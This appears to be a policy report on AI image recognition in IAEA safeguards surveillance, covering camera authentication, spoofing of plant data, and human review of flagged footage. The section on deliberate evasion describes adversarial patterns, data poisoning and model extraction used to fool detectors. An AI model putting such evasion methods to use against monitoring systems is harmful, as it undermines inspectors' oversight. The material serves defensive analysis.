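Software can check whether a new picture resembles the training pictures. One common method converts each picture into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from those of the nearest training pictures. Developers might set the limit on this distance so that 99% of ordinary pictures pass. With nearly 1,400 cameras each taking a picture every ten minutes, the remaining 1% would produce about 2,000 warnings a day. Looking for a lasting change at each camera, such as a whole day of unusual pictures, would be more practical. For a fixed camera, the software can also compare the positions of permanent features, such as door frames, to check whether the camera has moved.

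These checks should detect new lamps or a displaced camera well. They are less suited to detecting a small unfamiliar container in an otherwise familiar hall, because most of the picture is unchanged. Predicting the next picture is more sensitive to local changes. Smith, Hannasch and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Method For Spatio-temporal Detection Of Atypical Activity*, used this approach to highlight the unexpected parts of each picture, and identified unusual activities that they had staged at Sandia's irradiation facility. But ripples and onlookers also received high scores in the earlier PredNet trial, so inspectors would need to decide how many such warnings they could tolerate. After a warning, the safest response is to return to simple motion detection or full human review until someone has tested the model under the new conditions.

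Such testing has to take place at the site, but repeating a full validation after every change would be impractical. Showing a miss rate below 10% takes at least 29 independent events per model, so testing 4,000 local models would take at least 116,000. The IAEA could reserve full tests for the most important cameras and run a few staged events at the others after a change of lamps, camera or cask. These would reveal a complete failure but not a moderate loss of recall.

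Retraining also has risks. Active learning favours pictures that the model classifies with low confidence, so if the model misclassifies a new cask with high confidence, the software may never select it for the inspector to label. Adding some randomly chosen pictures would help, but casks are so rare that a small random sample might contain none. Choosing pictures from times when the operator declared a cask movement would be better. Inspectors also need to check what they are training the model to treat as normal, because a state could try to exploit gradual retraining.

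A new version of a model may recognise the new cask but become worse at recognising the old one. Developers therefore need to test each version on both old and new examples before using it. They should also record each version's training data and thresholds, and which footage it reviewed. If someone later discovers a fault, the agency can find the affected months and run the corrected model on the stored footage. This can reveal a missed event, but possibly long after the deadline for detecting a diversion.

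Experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop recommended testing in real conditions whether artificial training data helps. They also recommended using AI to detect malfunctions in surveillance equipment, which could catch a failing camera before it spoils the review. They urged benchmarks for satellite images, and a similar benchmark for surveillance would need footage from facilities that developers had not used for training, with separate scores for changes in lighting, camera position and cask type. The IAEA would have to keep adding footage as new casks are built.

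## Showing that an image is genuine and current

A detector that can handle every new lamp and cask is still useless if somebody has substituted the pictures it analyses. People use "spoofing" for several kinds of deception. A picture may come from a different camera, have been edited, or be an old picture passed off as new (replay). It may also be a genuine, current picture of a staged scene.

Data authentication deals with the first three possibilities but not with staging. The 2011 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* calls monitoring data trustworthy if they come from the intended source, have not changed in transit and belong to a particular time frame.

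| Question | Does data authentication answer it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Did this camera take the picture? | Yes | Nobody else has the camera's secret key |
| Has anyone altered the picture since? | Yes | The camera signed it before anyone could change it |
| Is the picture from the stated time? | Yes, if the signature also covers the time | The operator cannot reset the clock |
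| Was the scene what it appeared to be? | No | Other cameras, radiation detectors, measurements and visits |

Even a picture that passes all four tests may contain something designed to mislead recognition software, which is a separate problem.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature links a picture to a private key, a secret number stored only in the camera. The camera first condenses the picture into a short number called a digest, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered even a single pixel. It then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The reviewer's software checks the signature with a public key, a second number that anyone may know.

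In a toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33. If a picture's digest is 4, the camera raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The reviewer's software raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest, so the picture passes. If somebody edited the picture so that its digest was 5, the signature would no longer match, and they would need the private key to make a new one. Anyone could work out a key this small, but real ones are hundreds of digits long.

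A valid signature shows that a particular camera took a picture and that nobody has changed it, but not that the picture gives a true impression. Suppose the clock on the wall of a storage hall is two hours slow. At four o'clock, the camera photographs the clock showing two and signs the picture. The signature is valid, but anyone who relies on the wall clock will get the time wrong. Similarly, a valid signature on a picture of a cask labelled "empty" proves that the camera recorded the label, not that the cask was empty.

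### From the lens to the reviewer

The signature is worthless if someone else obtains the private key, so the camera has to protect the key physically. According to the IAEA, its Next Generation Surveillance System cameras hold the image sensor, the critical electronics and the keys in a secure core. Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), a set of training slides, adds that the camera signs each image before encrypting it, and that the housing is designed to destroy the keys if someone tampers with it. The signature lets the agency trust the picture, while encryption mainly benefits the state, because it stops outsiders from viewing images that could reveal commercial secrets.

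Tamper-indicating housings must reveal that someone tried to get in, but they do not have to keep an intruder out. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), a chapter from the European safeguards research association ESARDA, explains that data count as authentic only if inspectors could recognise falsified data, which they could not do if someone could alter the equipment without leaving a trace.

Everything between the sensor and the electronics that sign its data needs this protection. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a plant where the builders had laid long cables without it, and several hundred metres of special conduit had to be added later. Signing the data close to the sensor avoids most of this expense, because signed data can travel over ordinary cables. At one or more sites, signed data crosses the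 host country's network and is stored on its computers.

The reviewer also has to know which public key belongs to which camera. A certificate, itself a signed statement, links the two. According to the Sandia slides, the inspectorate signs the certificates, so it does not have to rely on the operator for them. Spigolon, Sachy and colleagues (2020), in *Using Public Blockchain For The Management Of Public Key Infrastructure*, showed that a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, could manage the keys for safeguards sensors. This might help parties that distrust each other agree on a list of keys, but it would not make the private keys safer.

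The signature covers a clock reading or a counter as well as the picture, to establish the time. If someone submits last month's picture as today's, its signature is still valid but its time or number is wrong. If the record jumps from picture 582 to picture 584, the reviewer knows that one is missing, though not what it showed. Authentication cannot help after a state has removed the cameras. The clock also needs protection, so the IAEA's handbook calls for trusted clocks or a trusted time-stamping service, and for authentication of the commands that set a sensor's date and time.

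Cameras also send signed reports on their own condition, including battery levels and signs of tampering. For remotely monitored systems, the handbook provides for technicians to review these reports daily, although inspectors may review the pictures only every few weeks.

Before the IAEA authorises any of this equipment, its own experts or outside assessors search the design for flaws. They assume the adversary is the plant's operator, backed by the state. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, assume this adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. The security therefore cannot depend on keeping the design secret, which is presumably why the agency can publish so much about it. However, people carry out the search, and they cannot prove that they found every flaw.

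Authentication also creates work on site. Tolk and colleagues call for both systematic and random inspections of every tamper-indicating surface, for which the inspector needs an escort and sometimes scaffolding. They suggest that inspectors may need to examine equipment only after an anomaly if its own sensors are good enough to detect tampering. This would reduce visits considerably, but someone would still have to investigate the anomalies and restore trust in the equipment afterwards.

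Some cameras, such as the analogue ones the IAEA has used in very radioactive cells, cannot sign their pictures. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi, 2014) describes two other forms of protection. One is a chip that monitors the wiring for changes in real time. The other uses the faint pattern of noise unique to each image sensor, which can identify the camera. Preliminary tests on the IAEA's own images were promising. However, a noise match is a statistical judgement, so it seems better suited to supporting other evidence than to replacing a signature.

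Signatures also have to stay secure as computers and methods of attack improve. The handbook bases key length on how long the data need protection, and the record of a cask being loaded may matter for decades. In *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016) expected the IAEA to need new cameras from 2025, because the technology then in use dated from around 2007. The new system would have to run for at least ten years and meet the security challenges of the 2030s. The agency can protect old footage by keeping the originals in trusted storage and signing them again with newer methods while the old signatures are still secure.

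### Checking the scene itself

The signature protects the image only from the camera onward, so inspectors need other ways to check the view in front of the camera. In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues suggest using several cameras, each with another in its field of view. They point out that a clock in the scene helps little because its owner can set it to any time.

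One proposal is for the inspectorate to control a light that illuminates parts of the scene unpredictably, while software checks that each picture shows the expected effect. A mock-up at Sandia in 2014 used lights of four wavelengths. A blue spot on a toolbox was visible to the naked eye in a brightly lit room, although the software would need much less light to detect it.

Repeating the check makes it harder to fool with footage prepared in advance. If each of four lights were randomly on or off for each picture, there would be 16 combinations, and prepared footage would match five pictures in a row only about once in a million attempts. The team had not yet automated the check but expected no great difficulty in doing so, and thought the method could also work with ordinary surveillance cameras.

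The light would show that the camera was viewing a live scene, but not what was in the cask. A staged scene could support a false account of where the fuel was only if it matched the inspectors' measurements and seals and the operator's records.

### Equipment shared with the operator

Many plants have their own cameras, scales and radiation detectors, and the IAEA could save money by using them. Its safeguards agreements require it to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Sharing this equipment can also reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. Tolk and Zendel call sharing the only viable way to meet the agency's goals at highly automated plants.

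Shared equipment is harder to trust because the operator is the party under inspection. Operators normally repair and calibrate their instruments, update the software and see every reading. This is legitimate, but it gives them the access that tamper-indicating housings are meant to prevent. They also know exactly how well the equipment performs.

The IAEA's rules for joint use remove much of this access. The equipment stays under seal, the operator can open it only with agency staff present, and the agency approves and installs every software update. If an instrument fails, the operator may have to wait for the agency before repairing it. The IAEA may also hold back its readings until the operator has declared its own figures, so that the operator can't adjust the figures to match. These restrictions reduce the savings, and Tolk and colleagues suggest that joint use may be unsuitable if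 the operator needs the data at once.

Operators often ask why the IAEA does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that, in many cases, trusting operators would let them alter the equipment or the data, so the agency could no longer call its conclusions independent. They also write that, without adequate protection, "I don't know" is the only valid answer to whether anyone has ever tampered with the agency's equipment or data. Honest operators benefit from the protection too, because an error in unauthenticated data could put them under suspicion.

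In *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) looked for a plant where it would be worthwhile for the operator and inspectors to share equipment. They chose one that seals spent fuel into canisters for permanent burial, using Sweden's planned design as the example. Inspectors cannot see the assemblies once they are in a canister, and nobody will measure them again after burial, so losing a record would be especially serious. The operator's cranes and transport vehicles can record the mass and direction of each load. The IAEA could use these data, which are probably not commercially sensitive, to follow each assembly through the plant almost in real time.

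Sandia developed a device to obtain such data without taking over the crane. It copies the signal from the operator's instrument, as close to the sensor as possible, and sends the inspectorate a signed and encrypted duplicate. The developers tested it at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel factory. As with a camera, the signature protects the data only after it is signed, so inspectors still have to check that the instrument measures correctly, for instance by weighing a known load.

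### Detecting falsified plant data

Inspectors may be able to check unprotected instruments against a few protected ones. When a crane lifts a loaded cask, its motor draws power, the load sensor registers the weight, and a nearby radiation detector may record a rise in radiation. If the detector is authenticated and indicates a passing cask while the operator's crane data show no lift, the discrepancy needs explaining.

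Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, studied this idea at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). They used several kinds of example data from a nuclear facility to develop an algorithm to recognise operations of interest. They then assumed that some of the operator's instruments were authenticated and used machine learning to estimate how hard it would be to hide those operations by falsifying the other data without detection. The study is evidence that the approach is worth investigating, but the published abstract gives no detection or false-alarm rates to show whether inspectors could rely on it.

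Its value at a real plant would depend on which instruments were authenticated. A load sensor might reveal a lot about the crane, for example, while an office thermometer would reveal nothing. The normal relationships between instruments also change when the operator replaces a motor or moves a detector, and the software could wrongly flag this as tampering.

In a related project described by PNNL (2022), Wilson and researchers from Sandia built a virtual reprocessing plant and trained a model to recognise diversion in its process data. Success at this task would not show that the model could also recognise falsified data, so an inspectorate would need both abilities.

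### What AI-generated images change

Generative AI changes little for a camera that signs its pictures. Experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop on AI observed that models could already generate high-quality video, and warned of disinformation on an unprecedented scale. But the verification software checks a picture's signature, not how real it looks, so it rejects any fake without a valid signature, however realistic. In the toy example, a forger without the number 7 would fail even with a perfect picture of the pool. The designers had already assumed an adversary with a state's resources, which could have hired skilled forgers long before generative AI.

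AI may still affect authenticated cameras indirectly. The workshop's experts warned that AI agents could carry out large-scale social engineering, tricking people into giving away access or information. The people and computers that manage the keys therefore need protection as well as the cameras.

The change is much greater for pictures from open sources, which Wagman and Nicula-Golovei say include commercial satellite images. A satellite image that the agency buys directly at least has a known supplier, and analysts can compare it with another company's image of the same site. A video posted online may have no traceable source. A fake video of lorries taking uranium cylinders out of a tunnel could lead the agency to waste scarce inspection time or question a state unfairly. A government could also dismiss a genuine video as a fake, and the agency might be unable to prove otherwise.

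Remedies suggested at the workshop include specially trained AI models, fact-checking tools and better training for staff. Models that detect fakes miss some and raise false alarms, and their results on last year's fakes may be a poor guide to how well they detect this year's. Independent corroboration seems safer, for example from a satellite image taken on the same day or a visit to the site.

Ordinary cameras may gradually acquire some of the protection that safeguards cameras have. SDM Magazine, a security trade publication, reports on a specification from ONVIF, a standards body for security equipment, that has each camera sign its video with its own key as it records. A second standard, Content Credentials, lets viewers trace where a picture or video came from and what has happened to it since. Neither standard includes a check of the camera's housing by an inspector. A missing signature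 would not prove that a video was fake, since many genuine recordings will still come from cameras and phones that do not sign them.

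## Deliberate evasion of image-recognition software

A camera's digital signature can prove that a picture is genuine, but someone may still have arranged the scene to mislead the software that reviews it. A miss rate measured in a test is an average over the test events, so it is a reasonable guide to how often the software will miss casks that cranes or shadows hide by chance. It can understate misses during deliberate diversion, because a state that wants to divert fuel can choose the time, container and route, and has good reason to choose those the software handles worst.

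### Average and worst case

A detector that misses 50 of the 1,000 events in a test has a 5% miss rate, whether the misses are random or all of one kind. If they are random, a state has a 5% chance of escaping notice whatever it does. But if all 50 are events of one unusual kind that the detector never recognises, a state that knows this can evade it every time.

A second detector with the same miss rate may help a great deal or not at all, depending on why the two detectors fail.

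| Why each detector misses 5% of events | Both miss, on average | Both miss, if the state chooses the event |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, independent of each other | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Each always misses a different kind of event | 0% | 0% |
| Both always miss the same kind of event | 5% | 100% |

Multiplying the two models' miss rates gives the probability that both miss the same object only if their errors are independent. The models may well share a weakness, because an input designed to fool one model can also fool another. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, link this to similarities in how different models separate categories.

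Testers can look for shared weaknesses by comparing which events the detectors missed, not just how many. But if the test contains no events of the kind that both detectors miss, both can get a perfect score and still fail against a state that has found the weakness.

The state also needs the evasion to keep working. If the diversion took five movements and the evasion had a 90% chance of hiding each one, the chance of all five going unnoticed would be only 59%, assuming independent failures. If the evasion relied on a permanent weakness, the fifth movement would be no riskier for the state than the first.

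### Types of attack

Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, names four threats to software that analyses satellite images for arms control in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025). Evasion means arranging an input so that a trained model misreads it. Data poisoning means tampering with the examples from which a model learns. Model extraction means working out a model's design or parameters, usually from its outputs. Data inference means using a model to learn about its training data. *The emerging AI battlespace*, Jingjie He's May 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, returns to these threats.

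The same four threats apply to surveillance cameras. Evasion could hide a cask movement, and model extraction would help a state prepare that evasion. Data inference mainly threatens honest states, whose confidential pictures may be in the training data. Poisoning matters most where inspectors keep retraining a model on new footage. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar problem in industrial control systems, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker who can influence that data may be able to make the detector overlook a later attack.

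*Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020), a study of nuclear security for Idaho National Laboratory, listed attacks of these kinds. Researchers had demonstrated all of them in academic settings, but Sample and Eggers did not consider every one viable in operation, and rated none as a greater concern than ordinary cyber risks.

### What an attacker must know and control

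An attacker may know everything about a model, including its training data, or almost nothing. Researchers often assume full knowledge to measure the worst case, so a high success rate in such a test does not show how often a real attacker would succeed.

The attacker also needs some control over what the model processes or learns. The table adapts Vassilev and colleagues' list of capabilities.

| What the attacker can do | Do authenticated cameras prevent it? |
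|---|---|
| Alter the picture after the camera has signed it | Yes, because the signature no longer matches |
| Change the scene in front of the camera | No |
| Influence the training data | Partly: they exclude forged pictures but not staged scenes |
| Alter the model or its code | No, this depends on the security of the agency's computers and suppliers |
| Submit trial pictures and see the model's answers | No, but the agency can keep the model out of operators' reach |

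In 2023, Farley and Katinas of Sandia reported in *Deep Deception* that an otherwise highly accurate model misclassified every attacked image in a test on safeguards-type pictures. The test assumed that the attacker could alter the images themselves. Authentication rules this out as long as the camera's keys and housing are secure and the agency checks the signature before running the model. The finding is therefore a good reason to authenticate cameras, but weak evidence that a state could hide a cask from an authenticated camera.

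It is harder to take control of the scene away from the operator, who runs the plant and decides where things go. But changing a scene is much less precise than editing a file. The arrangement has to work under the hall's real lighting and must not look suspicious to an inspector who visits or happens to open the picture.

### The RAND study

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND examined whether attackers could meet such conditions in a military operation. They imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with aerial cameras, radar and intercepted communications. They studied attempts to hide the asset but not the use of decoys. They did not assess whether an enemy could break into US computers to alter the data, although several experiments used digitally altered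 inputs as a best case for the attacker.

One experiment measured how much the attacker gains from inside knowledge. The target was a simple model that sorted small pictures into ten categories with 73% accuracy. The attacker could alter every pixel.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's architecture | 10% |
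| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would have been right 10% of the time, so even the least informed attacker made the model almost useless. Zhang and colleagues caution that results will vary from case to case. The pictures in this collection are very uniform, so the attacker's substitute model may have resembled the target more closely than it would in practice.

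Their field test was much less favourable to the attacker. The team drove a Jeep around a remote site, with and without printed patterns, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detectors. When the team added patterns digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patterns interfered with detection at low altitude, but the effect disappeared as the drone climbed and the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers expected that an attacker would need patterns at least the size of a football field at the distances of real aerial surveillance.

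Simulated interference with radar images reduced a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining on examples of the interference brought it back to 56%. In an audio experiment, a tailored attack cut the accuracy of a speaker-identification system from 82% to 70%, while two cruder ways of degrading the recording cut it to 56% and 32%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military applications than academic research implies. They consider such attacks hard to design and deploy, and point out that other forms of deception are often cheaper and more effective.

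The attacker's difficulties are only partly reassuring for safeguards, because they came mainly from the drone's changing distance and angle. A surveillance camera in a storage hall may keep the same view for years.

The frequency of the pictures also differs. Assuming 30 frames a second and uncorrelated errors, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the software would still identify a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds even if an attack worked on 99% of video frames. With a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes, the same rate would mean one identification in nearly 17 hours. If a cask were in view for an hour, the software would have about a 6% chance of recognising it in at least one of the six pictures, or less if the errors were correlated.

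Other conditions favour the inspectors. An operator without access to the agency's model cannot easily check whether an evasion works, and a failed attempt leaves a signed picture in the agency's archive. The seals and radiation detectors also remain in place.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial system for detecting fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the software had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 evasion attempts, and the attackers had used fairly simple alterations instead of the optimised attacks common in research. Attackers would probably favour simple methods against safeguards too. A state might prefer to move material outside the camera's view or give a false account of a routine transfer, and better image recognition would do little against either.

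### Robustness of current models

RAND's field test used a detector design from 2015. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested eleven more recent models, six of them object detectors and five small vision-language models. They used full knowledge of each model to design a pattern that would hide a person from it, then added the pattern to photographs digitally. They counted only photographs in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size, so that simply covering part of the body would not count as a successful attack.

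The attacks succeeded against the detectors on 18.2% to 78.3% of those photographs and against the vision-language models on 9.2% to 57.7%. Success rates varied more within each group than between the groups, so an agency could not make its system safe just by replacing a detector with a vision-language model. Each model needs its own test, and the result may not hold for other pictures. On street scenes unlike those used to develop the patterns, the success rate rose for five models and fell for six, and ranged from 5.8% to 86.1%.

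Liang and colleagues also found that some models failed by drawing no box and others by drawing one in the wrong place. They consider a misplaced box potentially more dangerous, because a robot or vehicle may act on it. In surveillance review, a missing box seems worse, because a misplaced box labelled "cask" would still lead an inspector to open the picture.

The tests are a best case for the attacker, since they assume full knowledge of the model and leave out the effects of printing, lighting and the camera. They also cover only models small enough to run on portable devices. The IAEA processes its CANDU images on servers and could use larger models, which would need separate robustness tests. Even so, the results show that a model is not safe from these attacks just because it is recent.

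Developers can make models more robust through adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data. *PBCAT* (2025) reports a test on four real videos of people in clothing designed to defeat detectors. An ordinary detector often missed the people, while the same type of detector found them in most frames after adversarial training.

In the physical tests for *ARMOR* (2026), a study of aerial detection, an undefended model's confidence under attack was only 0.01. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.38, and the new training method raised it to 0.75. In a second test, with moving palm-sized toy cars and blurred pictures, the figures were 0.11, 0.23 and 0.59. The improvement carried over from digital attacks to physical ones, but these are confidence scores, and a few scenes with toy cars are not enough to establish a detection rate.

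Vassilev and colleagues write that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the *ARMOR* model did worse than the others on blurred pictures without an attack. The *PBCAT* researchers leave open whether this loss is unavoidable when training against physical attacks. An inspectorate could be worse off with a model that resists a rare attack but misses more ordinary cask movements. Running it alongside the ordinary model would avoid the choice but produce more false alarms.

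Some other methods can prove mathematically that no change to a picture below a certain size will alter the model's answer. This is useful against subtle edits but much less so against a rearranged scene, which may change a large part of the picture.

### Defences beyond the model

Jingjie He's framework for satellite analysis has six parts:

- control of access to data and models, and of their quality
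- more robust analytical systems
- better monitoring by the satellite systems
- greater knowledge and awareness among staff
- risk management that adapts as threats change
- plans for recovering when something goes wrong

Only the second is mainly about the model. The list allocates the work sensibly, but it does not show how much protection each part provides.

Sensors of different types seem the most valuable addition for safeguards. A pattern that misleads a camera has no effect on a radiation detector, so a state would have to defeat both at once by different methods. Grimes and colleagues explored this approach with plant data. Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining sensors, but warn that combining them badly can waste the benefit.

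The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a camera, radar and a laser sensor. Its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the path it had tracked. A majority vote among the sensor systems would not have solved the problem, because two of the three failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. In surveillance review, one authenticated radiation alarm should therefore be enough to have an inspector review the images, even if no image model has found anything.

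Changing the model gives limited protection. Zhang and colleagues considered splitting the training data among several models so that a defender could replace a stolen one. Models trained on a third of the data each had 10–12% accuracy under attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it. The team thought the method might be worthwhile only if theft of the model was likely.

If an agency already has several good models, running them all is better than choosing one at random. Suppose a state diverting nuclear material knows how to evade one of two models but not the other. Choosing a model at random would detect the diversion half the time, whereas running both would detect it every time.

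Reviewing stored footage with later models could also deter a state, even if any discovery came after the detection deadline, because the state would have to evade those models as well as today's software.

Software that looks for signs of manipulation has a poor record against determined opponents. Farley and Katinas demonstrated a way to detect altered images, but Vassilev and colleagues cite research that bypassed ten detection methods, and other work that found that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as resisting them. Such software deserves trust only after testers have tried to defeat it with full knowledge of how it works. For authenticated cameras, checking the signature already detects altered files more reliably.

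Unannounced visits can still catch a diversion when the image model has been fooled. Suppose that evidence of a diversion lasts 30 days and that inspectors arrive at random times, four times a year on average. The chance that at least one visit falls within the 30 days is about 28%, rising to about 63% with twelve visits a year. The state would still have to let the inspectors in, and they would have to make the right measurement.

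Frequent visits also take a lot of time. A one-day visit every month to each of the 1,367 places under safeguards in 2023 would have taken 16,404 days, more than the IAEA spent in the field that year. The agency would have to reserve monthly visits for the most sensitive material.

### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

Zhang and colleagues advise defenders to keep their training data and model parameters secret. But states under inspection want to understand how the IAEA judges them. Experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop recommended transparency and accountability to maintain trust, and Sample and Eggers argue for models whose decisions people can explain. Explaining why the software flagged one container and ignored another might help operators correct honest mistakes, but it could also help an operator who wants to evade detection.

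The agency can be open about its cameras' design because their security depends on a private key, but image-recognition models have no equivalent safeguard. In RAND's experiment, withholding all inside knowledge from the attacker raised the model's accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. Secrecy therefore seems worth keeping where it has few drawbacks, but it seems to offer too little protection to justify refusing all scrutiny.

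An inspected state mainly needs to be able to answer an accusation, and it can do that without the model's parameters. The IAEA can show the state the relevant picture, ask about the event and verify the material. If the finding rests on that verification, the state can dispute the evidence without knowing why the software raised the alarm. It can no longer do so if the agency ever treats the software's output as evidence in its own right.

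Other states rely on the IAEA to notice if a neighbour cheats, so they need to know how often the software misses things, including in the worst cases. The agency could publish its testing procedures and average results without much risk, but a detailed list of the events its models miss would show states how to evade them. A small group of experts from several countries could examine that list in confidence and report whether other safeguards measures would detect those events. States would have to trust the group, and agreeing on its members could be difficult.

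## What human reviewers add and where they fail

Inspectorates usually answer concerns about software errors by promising to keep a "human in the loop". The phrase covers at least four arrangements, which differ greatly in how likely a person is to notice something the software missed.

### Four kinds of human oversight

In full review with hints, an inspector looks at all the footage, and the software only marks things that may matter. In flagged-only review, the inspector looks only at the software's alarms. An audit adds a random sample of the footage that raised no alarm. With sign-off, an official approves the final conclusion, usually based on reports and summaries.

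Suppose the software finds 95% of events and the inspector recognises 90% of the events in the footage he or she looks at.

| Arrangement | What the person looks at | Events found |
|---|---|---|
| Full review with hints | Everything | 90% |
| Flagged-only review | The software's alarms | 85.5% |
| Flagged-only review with a 10% audit | The alarms and a tenth of the rest | 85.95% |
| Sign-off | Reports and summaries | No more than the earlier review found |

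In flagged-only review, the inspector sees only what the software flags. If the software flags 95% of real events and the inspector recognizes 90% of those, together they detect 85.5%. The inspector can't recover the 5% that the software misses, and wrongly dismisses another 9.5%. On these figures, adding a person lowers detection, but it also removes false alarms that would otherwise lead to inquiries about shadows and cranes. The IAEA's CANDU system and the European Commission's tool both seem closest to this arrangement.

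Auditing a tenth of the unflagged footage raises the detection rate by only 0.45 percentage points (5% × 10% × 90%), but it lets the agency estimate how much the software misses. Suppose cameras at many plants recorded 1,000 events in a year. The inspector would confirm about 855 flagged events and find an average of 4.5 more in the audit, which implies about 45 in all the unflagged footage. Those 45 are 5% of the combined total of 900, which matches the software's true miss rate.

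The inspector's own misses cancel out of this estimate only if he or she recognises flagged and unflagged events equally well. An inspector who recognised half of the unflagged ones would estimate the software's miss rate at about 2.8%. Small audits are also uninformative. If a plant had 100 events and the software missed five, the audit would have a 62% chance of finding none of the five.

An official who signs a conclusion may notice that the camera record disagrees with the accounts or with a report on a seal, but cannot learn of an event from a summary that omits it.

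### The Sandia experiments

The comparison above assumes that people look equally carefully with and without the software. Sandia researchers Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, which reports five experiments with 1,435 online participants, after excluding others for inattention or very low accuracy.

Each participant looked at 120 cloudy grey pictures of ten letters and decided whether one of the letters was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters had an off-centre crossbar, which made them look a little like an L. In most of the experiments, 60% of the pictures contained a centred T. The task needs no expertise, but it is hard enough that people make mistakes.

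In four of the experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, which let them control how often the "model" was wrong and in what way. A false alarm was a box around an L in a picture with no target. A miss was a target with no box. In a combined error, the box was around an L while the target was elsewhere in the picture. Participants knew that the boxes might be wrong.

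Without boxes, 37 participants classified 80% of the pictures correctly and found about 74% of the targets. The second experiment gave 208 people boxes that were right between 50% and 95% of the time, with the three kinds of error equally common. The table shows the results at three of the six accuracy levels.

| Pictures the model got right | Participants' overall accuracy | Model's false alarms they recognised | Model's missed targets they found |
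|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

Even a model that was right only half the time raised overall accuracy to 87%. But when the model missed a target, participants were less likely to find it than people who had no boxes. The comparison may understate this drop in detection, because only the second experiment was limited to workers with a record of good results.

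Whether the model helps on balance depends on which targets it misses. At 90% accuracy, eight of the 72 targets had no box or a box in the wrong place. A participant who accepted the 64 correct boxes and found half of the other eight would find 94% of all targets, compared with 74% without help. That is a large gain if the misses are random, but a state diverting material would try to make the model miss its activity, and participants did worse on missed targets with the model than without it.

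The third experiment, with 587 people, varied the mix of errors the model made. When its only errors were misses, participants found 48% of the missed targets if the model was 70% accurate and 37% if it was 90% accurate, although this decline was not statistically significant. Participants did worse overall than those in the second experiment because the researchers could not recruit enough workers with the higher qualification.

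Response times suggest two kinds of failure. People who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not checked the letter in the box. With missed targets, right and wrong answers took about equally long, so many participants were apparently searching the picture and still not finding the T. Telling people to be more careful might reduce the first kind of failure but is unlikely to help much with the second.

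The last two experiments tested such instructions. Warning people that the model might miss targets had no significant effect, and those who were warned found only 30–32% of the targets it missed. A general warning about model errors worked better than a plain request to classify every picture correctly. The most effective instruction was that pictures without a target mattered most. Participants seem to have responded by searching the pictures without a box more thoroughly. At 70% model accuracy, they found 51% of the missed targets, compared with 28% for those who received the plain request. At 90% accuracy, the figures were 38% and 30%.

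Gastelum (2020) presented an earlier experiment from the same programme, in which a correct mark raised the share of targets found from 74% to over 90% and cut the average response time from 4.3 seconds to under 2.9. A mark in the wrong place lengthened it to 4.9 seconds. Marks on the picture helped more than text or a chart beside it. When the model missed a target, people did about as well as they did unaided. The model was deliberately poor, so they may have been reluctant to rely on it.

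Matzen and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who earned $2 each, had little reason to try hard. Inspectors have far more at stake and would probably do better. But most of the pictures contained targets, and inspectors have the harder task of finding rare ones. The researchers also had few errors to measure at the highest accuracy levels, with only four pure misses per person at 90% in the second experiment.

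### Experts and novices

The Sandia team repeated the test with photographs closer to safeguards work (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*). Participants looked for the wide, narrow-waisted cooling towers found at many power stations. Other photographs showed chimneys, windmills or plumes of steam. The simulated model was right 80% of the time. Online workers served as novices, and a small group of Sandia's nuclear fuel cycle specialists as experts.

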